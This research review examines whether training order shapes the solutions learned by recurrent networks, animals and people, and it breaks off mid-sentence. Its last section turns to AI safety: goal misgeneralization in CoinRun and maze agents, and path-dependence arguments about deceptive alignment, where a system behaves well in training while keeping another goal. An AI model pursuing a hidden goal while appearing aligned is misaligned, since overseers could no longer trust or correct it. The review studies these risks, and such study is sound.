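A learner that depends on rewards faces a further obstacle, because it learns nothing until it does something right. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) analyses this mathematically for a learner that makes *T* two-way choices in each episode and changes its weights only if all of them are correct. At first the learner is guessing, so with eight choices it earns a reward in about one episode in 256.

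The target task combines several component tasks, each with its own inputs and weights. A further set of weights determines how much each component contributes to the choice. A learner can practise the components separately before combining them, or start with the combined task. For a single component, the time needed grows as

$$\tau_{\text{component}} \sim \frac{2^{T-2}}{\eta(T-2)}$$

where η is the learning rate. Once the learner has mastered the components, it has only to adjust their contributions and is no longer guessing. Suppose there are two components and the cosine of the angle between the initial and correct contributions is 0.5. The learner then makes about two choices in three correctly from the start, and earns a reward in about one episode in 26.

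When the learner starts with the combined task, the time it takes to learn each component also depends on that component's initial contribution. Halving this contribution makes early learning of the component about four times slower. Learning one component speeds up learning of the others, because rewards become more frequent. For two components with the initial contributions just described and a learning rate of 1, Lee and colleagues' approximations give a total of about 85 units of time for direct training and 23 for training on the components first. Most of the 23 units are spent learning the components themselves.

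Training on components also protected learners from noise. When updates to the contributions were noisy but updates to the components were not, these learners succeeded in conditions where direct training failed.

The order of the components made no difference in this model. Each component has its own inputs and weights, so practising one does not change the others. Lee and colleagues expect order to matter when the components are correlated, because a learner could then use part of one to learn another, but they did not test this. Their model could not have shown path dependence anyway. If the overall size of the weights is fixed, essentially one set of weights solves the combined task, and every successful learner must reach it regardless of its history.

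A curriculum can also fail to make search easier. In *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, the obvious strategy was to add one step to the required sequence of actions whenever a simulated animal succeeded reliably. This strategy failed when the animal's untrained chance of getting the new step right was below about 15%.

The failure came from how reward learning works. After the trainer adds a step, the animal performs the old sequence correctly but gets no reward. Each unrewarded attempt lowers the value it attaches to the last action it had learned, and this decrease then spreads back to earlier actions. If the animal finds the new step quickly, rewards restore the old values. Otherwise it unlearns the sequence and has to start again.

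A better trainer made the task easier again as soon as performance began to fall. The rule that worked well raises the difficulty when the success rate is high, keeps it constant while the animal is still improving, and lowers it when improvement stops. Artificial agents trained with the same rule learned to follow a broken odour trail with a single reward at the end. Agents that started with the hardest trails never earned a reward during training.

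All these results concern whether a learner succeeds and how soon. An agent that never finds the reward has no solution to compare with that of an agent that does. Shaping could still affect which solution is learned if two behaviours earn the same reward and shaping makes one easier to find. A learner that has settled on that behaviour has no reason to explore the other. None of these simulations included two such behaviours.

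This mechanism also barely applies to most of the recurrent networks in the debate, because they learn from target outputs and do not have to find a reward.

### Later training that overwrites earlier training

Later training may also interfere with the effects of early training and erase them. In *One step back, two steps forward*, Beer and Barak (2018) studied interference between trials of a single task. Their 500-unit networks had to remember a value between 1 and 5 and keep producing it for up to six seconds. Training changed only the output weights, but the output fed back into the network, so these weights could still create fixed points.

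Beer and Barak compared two learning rules. The simpler one, least mean squares (LMS), changes each output weight in proportion to the current error and the unit's activity. The other, FORCE, also tracks the directions in state space that activity has visited and makes smaller changes along them. After 300 trials, FORCE had produced an approximate line attractor and almost perfect memory. The network trained with LMS had a single fixed point, at the last value it was trained on, and another 10,000 trials did not help.

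The explanation lies in how similar the activity is for different values. Let **r**₁ and **r**₂ be the activity patterns for two values, and let *e*₂ be the error on the second. One LMS step on the second value changes the output for the first by

$$\Delta(\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{r}_1) = -\eta\,e_2\,(\mathbf{r}_2^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{r}_1)$$

If the patterns are at right angles, the last factor is zero and learning one value doesn't change the other. If they are nearly parallel, each trial undoes most of the learning from the previous trial.

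If the values keep coming back, this interference delays learning but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the network trains on two values in turn, each time until the error on the current value is zero. Each full cycle multiplies the remaining error by the square of the cosine of the angle between the patterns. With a cosine of 0.5, reducing the error a hundredfold takes between three and four cycles. With a cosine of 0.99, it takes about 230. In Beer and Barak's simulations, a network practising the values 2 and 5 learned much faster than one practising 2 and 2.5. With LMS, the number of trials needed grew exponentially with the number of values, whereas FORCE needed one trial per value.

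The order of training values also affected learning. Beer and Barak presented nine values either in a random sequence or in steps from 1 to 5 and back. With LMS, error fell much faster for the random sequence, in which neighbouring trials were less alike. With FORCE, the difference between the two sequences was much smaller. A smooth progression can therefore work less well than a random order, at least when its steps differ in content and not in difficulty.

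When Beer and Barak erased FORCE's record of past activity after every trial, its results became almost identical to those of LMS. The effect of training order therefore depends on the learning rule, and nobody knows which rule animals use. In Beer and Barak's tests, a reward-based rule proposed as more realistic behaved like LMS, and the network retained only the last value it was trained on.

Interference predicts that most differences will fade during a shared final phase. If that phase mixes all the trials of the target task, it keeps restoring whatever an earlier stage overwrote. The bug-sorting networks fit this prediction, since a single mixed block removed the whole disadvantage of seeing the exceptions first. Effects of early training can survive in directions that the final task never uses, because LMS changes the weights only along **r**₁ and **r**₂. These surviving effects don't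 influence trained trials, but a new kind of trial might reveal them.

### When order should matter

These mechanisms concern what a network learned earlier. The order itself matters only if two networks that practised the same things for the same time, but in different orders, end up with different components.

In the model with two interchangeable features, the order of the early tasks makes no difference if the feature each task doesn't use is missing from its input, as in Lee and colleagues' model. Suppose one early task uses feature 1 and another uses feature 2, each for ten units of time, and either feature is enough for the target task. Both features start at a strength of 0.01, and each stays at the same strength while it is missing from the input. After both early tasks, the two strengths are close to 1 whichever task came first, and training on the target task then reduces each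 to a half.

If the unused feature stays in the input but is unrelated to the answer, the second early task weakens the feature that the first one strengthened, from about 1 to about 0.05. Training on the target task preserves the ratio between the two features' strengths, so the network relies on the more recently practised feature for about 95% of its answer. Switching the order of the early tasks reverses which feature dominates. This case resembles shaping that presents irrelevant colour during motion trials, but not shaping that removes the colour.

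The target task must also allow a choice of which features to use. In the dots task, a network has to use both motion and colour because the cue can make either one relevant, so no training order can lead it to ignore one of them. The order could at most affect how the network selects between them. Easy-to-hard training keeps the same features relevant throughout, which is another reason to expect it to affect the speed of learning more than the solution, unless the easy trials permit a shortcut.

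The length and type of final training determine how much of the difference remains. Small learning rates, silent units and rules that protect past learning help preserve it, while rich learning can remove it more easily. If one component is only slightly better than a competing one, the effect of different training histories may be visible in a short experiment but disappear in a long one.

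## Whether animals and people show the same dependence on training history

If early training can determine which solution a network reaches, animals that learned a task by different routes should sometimes solve it differently, and recordings from their brains should show this. Networks given an animal's training history should also resemble its brain more closely than networks trained directly on the final task. Both predictions are hard to test because researchers cannot train the same monkey twice from the same starting point. Any comparison of training routes therefore includes differences between individuals, which are like the differences between random seeds in networks, and most experiments have too few animals to average them out.

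### Monkeys that reached one task by two routes

In *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history*, Latimer and Freedman (2023) compared recordings from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of four monkeys performing the same task. LIP is a part of parietal cortex that responds to visual motion and is active in many decision tasks.

On each trial, the monkey saw moving dots (the sample), waited about a second, and then saw more moving dots (the test). A fixed boundary divided the directions of motion into two categories. The monkey had to release a touch bar if the sample and test directions belonged to the same category and keep holding it otherwise. Two nearly opposite directions could therefore match, while two neighbouring directions with the boundary between them did not.

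Before learning the categories, monkeys D and H had trained extensively on a finer task with the same kind of stimuli and responses, in which only identical directions counted as a match. Monkeys B and J had practised only a coarse version, in which the test direction was either identical or opposite to the sample. Every correct answer in the coarse version was also correct under the category rule. After training on categories, all four monkeys had a median score of at least 90% per session.

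Latimer and Freedman compared the recordings by fitting a statistical model that describes the activity of many neurons with a few shared patterns. They then measured how much better the model predicted activity on new trials when it included the exact direction of motion as well as the category.

| Monkey | Earlier training | Neurons | Gain from adding direction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
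| B | Coarse | 31 | 1.0 |
| J | Coarse | 29 | 0.2 |
| D | Fine | 137 | 1.9 |
| H | Fine | 114 | 9.9 |

In B and J, activity mainly separated the two categories. In D and H, it still traced an ellipse on which neighbouring directions of motion lay side by side, much as it had during the finer task. In D, the long axis of the ellipse turned until it separated the categories. In H, the ellipse stayed nearly circular, but activity also came to represent category along a separate direction in state space, and activity along it persisted through the delay.

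The pairs also differed in how well they kept the remembered sample apart from the incoming test. Latimer and Freedman trained a decoder to read the sample's category just after the test appeared, using only trials on which the two categories matched, and then applied it to trials on which they differed. A decoder trained this way could learn to read the test's category instead of the sample's, in which case it would be wrong when the two differed. On those trials, the decoder did better than chance in B and J and worse than chance in D and H.

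The monkeys' errors are consistent with this. When sample and test were similar, D and H did better on matching trials than on non-matching ones, as if similarity still counted towards a match. B and J did as well or better on non-matching trials. The tendency in D and H was weaker but still present after 78 and 65 further training sessions, respectively.

The history view predicts this combination of high accuracy, different representations and a leftover habit. But the gains in the table differ almost as much between monkeys with the same history (4.4 points on average) as between monkeys with different histories (5.3 points), so Δ, the measure used for networks with different seeds, is only 0.9. The actual division gives the largest Δ of the three possible ways to divide four monkeys into two pairs, which would happen by chance one time in three.

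Other measures separate the pairs more cleanly. During the delay, for example, spike timing in B and J showed a rhythm of about 12 to 14 Hz that D and H lacked. But with only four animals, even a perfect separation has the same one-in-three probability of occurring by chance. Latimer and Freedman acknowledge that they cannot measure the effect of training history relative to individual differences.

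The last phase of training also differed, since only D and H had an extra stage that concentrated on directions near the boundary. During the recordings, the closest directions on opposite sides of the boundary were 45° apart for D and H and 60° apart for B and J. The 45° discrimination is harder and could explain some of the errors on similar stimuli, although all four monkeys had trained on a larger set of directions.

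Later training also changed LIP. Sarma, Masse and colleagues recorded from the same monkeys before and after they learned a motion categorisation task. After this training, activity during the delay encoded what the monkey had to remember, which it had not done in the earlier, finer discrimination task. Any lasting effects of the discrimination training therefore did not prevent LIP from adapting to the new task.

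A similar comparison in prefrontal cortex used one monkey per training history. In *Encoding of Spatial Attention by Primate Prefrontal Cortex Neuronal Ensembles*, a monkey with long experience of motion tasks had no more neurons selective for the attended location than expected by chance. Across this monkey and a second one trained only on a spatial attention task, selectivity for location was inversely related to selectivity for motion. The paper suggests training history as one possible explanation, but two monkeys could differ in this way for many other reasons.

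### Rats that learned a second rule

A rat experiment comes closer to the comparison needed to test for path dependence. Maor, Atwell and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning*, trained five rats on two rules, one after the other, and four control rats on only the second rule. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) throughout, including during learning.

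On each trial, the rat smelled one of eight odours and could respond at a fluid well or hold back. Under the "non-match" rule, a response earned sugar water if the odour differed from the one on the previous trial. The rats took nine or ten sessions to learn this, but they reached 80% correct within one session when given eight new odours. The rule then changed to "cue identity", under which four of the odours were always rewarded and the other four never were. The odours and the overall chance of reward stayed essentially the same.

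The two groups were about equally accurate over training on the cue-identity rule (p = 0.75), though the controls reached the learning criterion in fewer trials in some sessions. The controls made errors at random, while rats that knew the old rule responded too often when an odour differed from the previous one. This bias faded as training continued, then returned temporarily when the second set of odours came back.

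A difference in the OFC lasted longer. By the end of training on the non-match rule, about a quarter of the recorded neurons distinguished matching from non-matching trials. After the switch, about 5% still did, even once the rats followed the new rule. The control rats had almost no such neurons (p < 0.001). The groups did not differ in the proportion of neurons that tracked the relevant rule (p = 0.84).

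This is some of the best evidence that an animal's training history has a lasting effect on its brain, because the groups ended on the same task with similar scores. However, the statistical test treated sessions from the same rat as separate observations, so the evidence from nine rats is weaker than the p-value suggests. The controls also had less training overall, and no group learned an unrelated rule first. Learning such a rule is unlikely to produce neurons selective for non-matching odours, but it might affect how quickly rats learn.

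It is also doubtful whether the two groups reached different solutions. They encoded the relevant rule to the same extent, and the old rule remained as a signal that the new task did not need. The low-rank networks that learned to copy a teacher also kept traces of their history that did not affect the output.

The extra signal may still have affected learning, since rats learned the new rule faster when the OFC held a stronger representation of the old one. Maor and colleagues also temporarily inactivated the OFC in other rats while they learned the first rule, and these rats were later slower to learn the second. NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2026) summarises the work as showing that the brain can use an old rule as a scaffold for learning a conflicting one. The inactivation result is causal evidence that OFC activity during early training affects the speed of later learning, but it does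 not show that these rats ended up following the second rule differently.

### Shaped networks and the rat orbitofrontal cortex

Another set of OFC recordings can be compared directly with shaped networks. In *Rat Orbitofrontal Ensemble Activity Contains Multiplexed but Dissociable Representations of Value*, Zhou, Gardner and colleagues (2019) recorded from rats performing an odour-sequence task. The same groups of neurons carried information about both reward value and task structure, and an analysis could separate the two. The structural information predicted the rat's behaviour even on trials the rat got wrong.

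Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving schema representations in orbitofrontal ensembles during learning*, studied how such a representation develops. Each problem used 16 odours in four sequences of six positions. At each position, the rat had to judge whether the odour signalled a reward. Some odours were rewarded at one position and not at another, so the rat had to keep track of its place in the sequence. Later problems used new odours but kept the same structure.

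The rats learned successive problems faster. According to NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2021), activity in their orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) converged on a low-dimensional code that was shared across problems and across rats. The rats had the same task and the same shaping procedure, so either could explain why they shared a code.

In *Shaping Sequence Attractor Schema in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chu, Hong and colleagues trained leaky recurrent networks with a version of the same procedure. A network advanced from each early stage when its loss fell below 0.05.

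| Stage | What the network learned | Attractors |
|---|---|---|
| Single odours | The identity and reward of each of 16 odours | 16 separate attractors, one per odour |
| One set of sequences | The reward at each position, with the same odours | Six attractors along each sequence, linked in order |
| New problems | The same sequences with five new sets of odours | Three of the four sequences come to share one path |

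During the sequence stage, the attractor for each single odour gradually shifted towards that odour's position in the sequence. When activity near one of the new attractors was disturbed, it returned to the attractor, but most slowly along the direction leading to the next position. The next odour could therefore push the network onwards along an existing path. The network could attach new odours to this path without building another, and it learned later problems in fewer trials. Learning the odours first also reduced the total number of trials needed to learn the sequences, even counting the trials spent on the odours.

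Chu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks with the rats' orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) across the 24 combinations of sequence and position. Shaped networks correlated above 0.9 with the rats' OFC, and networks trained directly on the sequence problems correlated markedly less.

This result agrees with the history view, but the two groups of networks differed in more than the order of training. The shaped networks had to name the odours in the first stage, whereas the sequence problems only required networks to predict reward. Learning to name odours might improve the match at whatever stage it occurs. A useful control would be to train networks on sequences from the start while also training them to name the odours.

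A correlation between distances is also a coarse measure. With 24 trial types there are 276 pairs, and a few broad contrasts, such as rewarded against unrewarded positions, can account for much of the pattern. Geometric scores miss differences in dynamics, so a rat's neural activity could show the same distances as a shaped network even if the rat's brain lacked the network's attractors. The linked attractors are a prediction about the rat brain, and perturbation experiments would have to test it.

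### Habits from outside the experiment

Animals have a history before they enter the laboratory, and Hocker and colleagues relied on this when they gave their networks "kindergarten" tasks. *Recurrent networks endowed with structural priors explain suboptimal animal behavior*, by Molano-Mazón and colleagues (2023), makes a similar argument about a habit that makes rats miss rewards.

Rats chose between two options in a partly predictable sequence of trials. After a correct choice, they used the sequence to help make the next one. After an error, they largely ignored it, although it was just as informative. Networks trained only on this task used the sequence in both cases and outperformed the rats. Networks pretrained in an environment with more than two options learned to largely ignore the sequence after errors, as the rats did.

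The habit might make sense in environments with more options. When there are only two options and one is wrong, the other must be right, but when there are ten, an error still leaves nine. An animal adapted to environments with many options therefore has good reason to trust successes more than failures. The pretrained networks still represented the sequence after an error, but their dynamics temporarily kept it from influencing the choice.

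This account shows that a richer training history is enough to produce the habit in a network. Rats could have evolved the habit, or each rat could have learned it when young, and the account cannot establish which. Raising rats in environments where errors are more or less informative would help distinguish these possibilities.

Long training does not always remove such habits. In *Anterior cingulate neurons combine outcome monitoring of past decisions*, mice trained for about eleven weeks to judge whether lights were flashing quickly or slowly. The order of trials was random and the rule never changed, so earlier trials gave no useful information, but they still influenced the expert mice's choices. This habit could be a lasting effect of earlier experience, but it could also come from how mice learn from rewards.

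### Individuals with the same curriculum

Animals given the same training can also learn differently. Liebana and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, followed mice from their first sessions on a visual decision task until they were experts. The mice passed through different sequences of strategies, and a mouse's early biases predicted its strategy weeks later.

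One would expect this if learning builds on what is already there, as it does in the two-weight model. A mouse that starts out favouring one side may learn about stimuli on that side first. In the notation used for path dependence, however, these mice differed in their starting state θ₀ and shared the history *H*, so their early biases are more like a random seed than a curriculum. The result makes it more plausible that a curriculum could affect the strategy, since an early stage of training might create or remove a bias, but the experiment did not test this.

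*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan et al., 2024) reports that rats solved the same task in different ways after similar training. The rats heard a stream of sound pulses and, depending on a cue, had to judge either where most of them came from or whether most were high or low in pitch. This is the same kind of problem as the dots task, and a brain could solve it by changing its inputs or its selection vector. All the rats performed well, but they relied on different mixtures of these mechanisms.

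Such variation among rats complicates any comparison between curricula. If rats with the same training history vary across much of the range of possible solutions, a study with only a few animals per group cannot detect a moderate shift in the average. Averaging the recordings within a group could also produce a mixture of solutions that no single rat uses, and a network that matched the average would then resemble none of the animals.

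### Training order in people

Experiments on people can have far more participants per curriculum than experiments on animals. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to four training orders, 50 to each. They first tried the same orders on small feedforward networks and used the results to predict how people would do.

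People watched dots that were mostly yellow or mostly blue and moved mostly up or down. The correct key followed an exclusive-or rule, so "yellow and up" and "blue and down" required one key, and the other two combinations required a second key. After 100 training trials, everyone had the same 16 hard test trials.

In the ascending order, the motion became gradually harder to see. In the hard order, it was hard to see throughout, and the random order mixed easy and hard trials. The "bad" order used the same range of difficulty but began mostly with one half of the combinations, such as the two yellow ones, and ended mostly with the other half. Someone who sees only yellow dots can be right every time by responding to motion alone, but that rule is always wrong for blue dots.

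The table gives the percentage of people and networks that scored above 65%.

| Training order | People, end of training | People, test | Networks, end of training | Networks, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | 72 | 60 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Hard | 24 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 46 | 40 | 19.0 | 1.1 |
| Bad | 63 | 16 | 99.97 | 0 |

Both people and networks did best at test after the ascending order, and after the bad order both scored well in training but failed at test. The odds that a person answered a test trial correctly were about 1.9 times as high after the ascending order as after the hard one, and about 2.4 times as high as after the bad one. Most of the 16% of people who passed after the bad order may not have learned the rule, because someone guessing on 16 trials would score above 65% about 11% of the time.

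The networks matched people only partly. They were more accurate after the bad order than after the hard one, while people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders and tended to be higher after the hard one.

Strittmatter and colleagues then gave the networks up to a thousand times as much extra training, all on hard trials of the full task. Networks that had started with the hard or random order eventually caught up with the ascending group, but those that had started with the bad order never rose above chance. Elman described the same kind of failure with the exclusive-or function. Early training had a lasting effect even when later training was identical, but the effect was failure, not a different successful solution.

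Nobody knows whether people would also stay stuck. The experiment took about five minutes, and the test came straight after training. In the bad order, the last trials before the test came mostly from one half of the combinations, so people may have forgotten the other half or kept using the rule that had just worked. Rubruck's participants, who learned exceptions to a rule, also had no shared final block.

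The damage may also be less permanent in people than in these networks. Each network had only four hidden units, about the minimum for an exclusive-or, whereas a brain has many more units than the task needs. Strittmatter and colleagues also point to earlier work in which a curriculum did not significantly help a deep network. The similarity between people and small networks therefore suggests that both can settle early on a partial rule, but it gives little reason to expect people to keep that rule for a thousand times as long.

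### Networks that had practised switching tasks

Comparisons with human brain recordings raise a different difficulty. In *Convergent neural dynamical systems for task control in artificial networks*, Ritz, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to perform whichever of two tasks a cue indicated. They trained some networks only on single trials, and others on single trials for the first 90% of training and then on pairs of trials in which the task either stayed the same or changed. They trained 512 networks for each combination of training method and interval between trials.

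All the networks did about equally well on the first trial of a new sequence. On the second, the networks that had practised pairs did much better, mainly when the task changed. Their activity between trials moved to a neutral state, about halfway between the states for the two tasks. Ritz and colleagues measured this with a score of the form

$$\delta = \frac{d_A - d_B}{d_A + d_B}$$

where *d<sub>A</sub>* and *d<sub>B</sub>* are the distances from the network's state at the start of the trial to its later states for tasks A and B. The score is 0 at the midpoint and approaches −1 or 1 when the network is much closer to one of the tasks. From the midpoint, switching takes no longer a path than repeating. Networks without practice on pairs started the next trial far from this point, and on a switch they had to cross from one task's state to the other's.

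Ritz and colleagues then fitted the same kind of statistical model to the networks and to electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity at the scalp from two groups of 30 and 26 people switching between tasks. On three measures, the human recordings were closer to the networks that had practised pairs. People's activity followed a similar course on switch and repeat trials, started near the midpoint, and responded more strongly to the cue when the task changed. Activity also started nearer the midpoint in the group with longer pauses between trials, as it did in networks with longer pauses.

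The match is impressive, but it is not evidence for path dependence, because the two kinds of network differed in their final task as well as their history. Training on single trials does not reward a network for preparing for the next trial. The task view predicts the same result, since switching between tasks favours a neutral starting point. To test the effect of history, Ritz and colleagues would have to end all training with the same pairs of trials and vary what came before. For example, one group could learn single trials first, as in the experiment, while another trained on pairs from the start. If both groups moved to the neutral state, the final task would be enough to explain it.

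### From a match to a cause

A shaped network could resemble a shaped animal more closely than an unshaped network does because shaping produced the same solution in both. It could also do so because shaping helped the network learn the task properly, in which case it would resemble any animal that had learned the task, whatever that animal's history. The comparison by Chu and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because all the rats had been shaped.

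A better test needs two groups of animals as well as two groups of networks. Let *s*(*X*, *Y*) be the similarity between networks with history *X* and animals with history *Y*. The quantity of interest is

$$I = s(A,A) + s(B,B) - s(A,B) - s(B,A)$$

If history A simply makes networks better models of every trained animal, *I* is close to zero. Suppose networks with history A score 0.9 and networks with history B score 0.6, whichever animals they are compared with. Then *I* = 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.9 = 0. *I* is positive only if each kind of network particularly resembles the animals that share its history.

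Bowler's mouse experiment comes close to this design, because narrow shaping had similar effects on mice and networks, but the groups of mice differed in performance and in when their recordings began. The rat experiment of Maor and colleagues would be a good one to use for this design. Some networks could learn both rules in turn and others only the second, and each kind could be compared with each group of rats. The history view predicts that only networks that learned the first rule will keep a signal for non-matching odours, and that this signal will make them better models of the rats that learned both rules. Nine rats can be divided into groups of five and four in 126 ways, so a clean separation between these groups would be much less likely to arise by chance than one between two pairs of monkeys.

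Such experiments remain rare because training a monkey can take months, and a laboratory with a reliable shaping procedure has little incentive to try one that may fail. Researchers also tend to record only after an animal has mastered the task, and seldom keep detailed data from the shaping period. Latimer and Freedman recommend that experimenters report their animals' training histories, which would at least let others look for effects across laboratories. Differences between laboratories in equipment, rewards and recording sites would confound those comparisons.

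Even a clearly positive *I* would not show how the resemblance arose. A network and a brain could both keep a trace of an old rule while only the network used it to make decisions. Disrupting the trace in both after training, and checking whether the same errors appear, would be a more direct test than another similarity score. Maor and colleagues inactivated the OFC while rats learned the first rule, which shows that the region's activity mattered during that learning, but not whether the rats still used the surviving trace to solve the second task.

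## What training order implies for the goals a network acquires

A trace of an old rule can remain in a network unused, or it can affect what the network does in new situations. Such an effect matters for AI safety because developers train large systems in stages. A system that kept a goal from an early stage could behave well throughout later training and still pursue that goal in new situations.

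### When a task representation is a goal representation

A task representation is a goal representation only if it determines which outcome the system's behaviour tracks when circumstances change. By this standard, two networks can share a goal but have different solutions. For example, a network that adds up evidence on a line attractor and one that uses oscillations both report the larger total. Two maze-running agents can also have the same navigation skills but different goals, if they head for different objects.

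Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended objective, the reward a developer trains on, from the behavioural objective, the reward an agent appears to pursue. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the two differ in a new environment and the agent remains competent but earns little reward. This is distinct from a loss of capability, in which the agent no longer acts competently.

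To separate the two failures, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent was pursuing some reward, or that it was a device following fixed responses. In a small grid, they put the probability of goal-directedness above 0.999 for a policy that went to the goal's old location from a new starting point, and at 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck.

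An agent can score well on a task and still be drawn to something that doesn't help it reach the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed agents in a grid with two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. The agents picked up the key 67.3% of the time, while an agent indifferent to it should do so about half the time.

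### Two goals that earn the same reward

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor the first over the second.

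In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they went for the gem 89% of the time. Other agents were rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce, and they later collected far more keys than they could use.

An agent can also contain more than one such proxy. The CoinRun agents had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which predicted future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic alone would have expected it to stop at the wall.

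Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. Varying the position is less reliable in mazes, where agents trained to find cheese near one corner kept relying on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

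*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach the intended goal. If two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction ε of levels, and pursuing the wrong one loses Δ reward in those levels, average reward falls by only εΔ. With randomly placed coins in 2% of levels, an agent that always missed them would lose at most 0.2 points out of 10 on average. The paper instead proposes minimising the largest expected shortfall from the best achievable reward, so that a shortfall counts in full however rare the level. Current versions of this method reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it.

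These experiments show that reward can leave the goal undetermined, which is a precondition for training history to select it, but they do not show that history does so. The CoinRun agents were all trained from scratch and consistently learned to go right across several random seeds, which suggests that the task and training method favoured that goal.

### The argument that early training fixes the goal

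*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes how early training could determine which of these goals an agent learns. A feature learned early can "screen off" others that would serve the same function, as in the model with two interchangeable features. If "go right" already earns full reward, an agent has no need to learn about coins.

In one example, a network can develop either of two features but not both. One accompanies corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, and the other accompanies deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because doing so serves a different goal. Each grows out of a different earlier feature, so a small early intervention could decide which one the finished system has. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal which kind of model training has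 produced, so an estimate has to rest on what training tends to produce at a given level of performance.

If path dependence is high in this sense, a test halfway through training gives information about the final system, and an early correction may last. Developers would also have to copy one another's procedures closely to get the same result. If path dependence is low, later training can replace the early structure, and a reassuring result halfway through may be weak evidence about the final system. In one of Hebbar and Hubinger's examples, two systems appear to have settled on different features until a new component arises late in training and destroys both.

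Hebbar and Hubinger describe themselves as "mostly agnostic" about which case holds. Their definition of path dependence covers any sensitivity to the details of training, including the random seed, so two systems that acquire different goals from different seeds would count as path-dependent. Here, the same result would support the chance view. They leave open whether systems that vary more between runs also change less over the course of a run.

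Readers of the post offered evidence for both low and high path dependence. One pointed out that induction heads, components that help language models continue repeated patterns, form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes. Another cited "ossification", a finding about transfer between tasks, as evidence of high path dependence. A third doubted that one answer applied to all of machine learning and suggested treating the degree of path dependence as something developers could choose. The evidence from recurrent networks fits the third view best, since results vary with the task and the learning rate.

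### The argument that training finds the most probable function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, give a reason to expect low path dependence. They compared two ways of finding a network that fits a training set *S*. One is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches of data. The other is to draw weights at random until a network happens to fit. For a function *f* that fits *S*, the second method finds it with probability

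$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights express *f*, and *P*(*S*) is the total for all functions that fit. Functions that do not fit have probability zero.

For each experiment, Mingard and colleagues typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks on a binary classification task, such as judging film reviews. They identified each network's function by its answers on a test set, counted how often SGD found each function, and estimated each function's random-draw probability with an approximation for wide networks. The SGD frequencies closely matched the random-draw probabilities for several architectures, including LSTMs. The random-draw probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and simple functions that made few errors had by far the highest.

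This suggests that, among the goals that earn the reward, an agent usually acquires the one that random weights would most often express. If random weights express "go right" with probability 10⁻²⁰ and "get the coin" with probability 10⁻²³, the agent is a thousand times more likely to acquire the first, as long as both fit the data. The order of the data doesn't affect this, because fitting *S*₁ and then *S*₂ leaves the same functions as fitting them in reverse. Early interventions would therefore have little effect, and developers would have to change the training data or the architecture to get a different goal.

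A defender of the history view can reply that Mingard and colleagues' networks, like those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, all started from random weights, so the results cannot show what happens after a curriculum. Mingard and colleagues also used ordinary test inputs, whereas different goals lead to different behaviour on unusual inputs. An agent's behaviour also affects what it learns from, so an agent that runs to the right from the start gathers most of its experience on the way to the end wall.

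Mingard and colleagues' side has a good answer to the first point. If one function is far more probable than its rivals, the weights that express it fill far more of weight space, and noisy training has many chances to reach them. Early training would need to leave a barrier, such as silent units or a loss of plasticity, to prevent this. But the size of a region does not show how long a network takes to reach it, and training time is limited. Mingard and colleagues also found smaller differences that depended on the optimizer and batch size, so the training procedure had some effect even among random starts.

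### Maze agents trained on two goals in turn

Few experiments vary the earlier stages of training and then test what an agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 108 maze agents. Each goal was an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. They first trained twelve agents on one goal each for three million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another three million steps on each of eight red or black goals, producing 96 two-stage agents. This design makes it possible to compare agents that had different first goals but the same second stage.

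The tests placed two objects in a maze, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had colours or shapes that never appeared as goals in training. The agents' choices were fairly coherent, since a single score per object predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

Brown and Young found that features from the first goal kept much of their value after the second stage of training, even when the second goal did not include them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more valuable and the new one gained less than it otherwise would have. Order mattered in this case because the feature learned second was at a disadvantage. They saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

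They explain these results with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the goal's value to a fixed target. A simplified version treats all features as equally easy to learn. Let **w** list the feature values, let **φ** mark the features the goal has, and let the target be 1. A completed stage changes the values to

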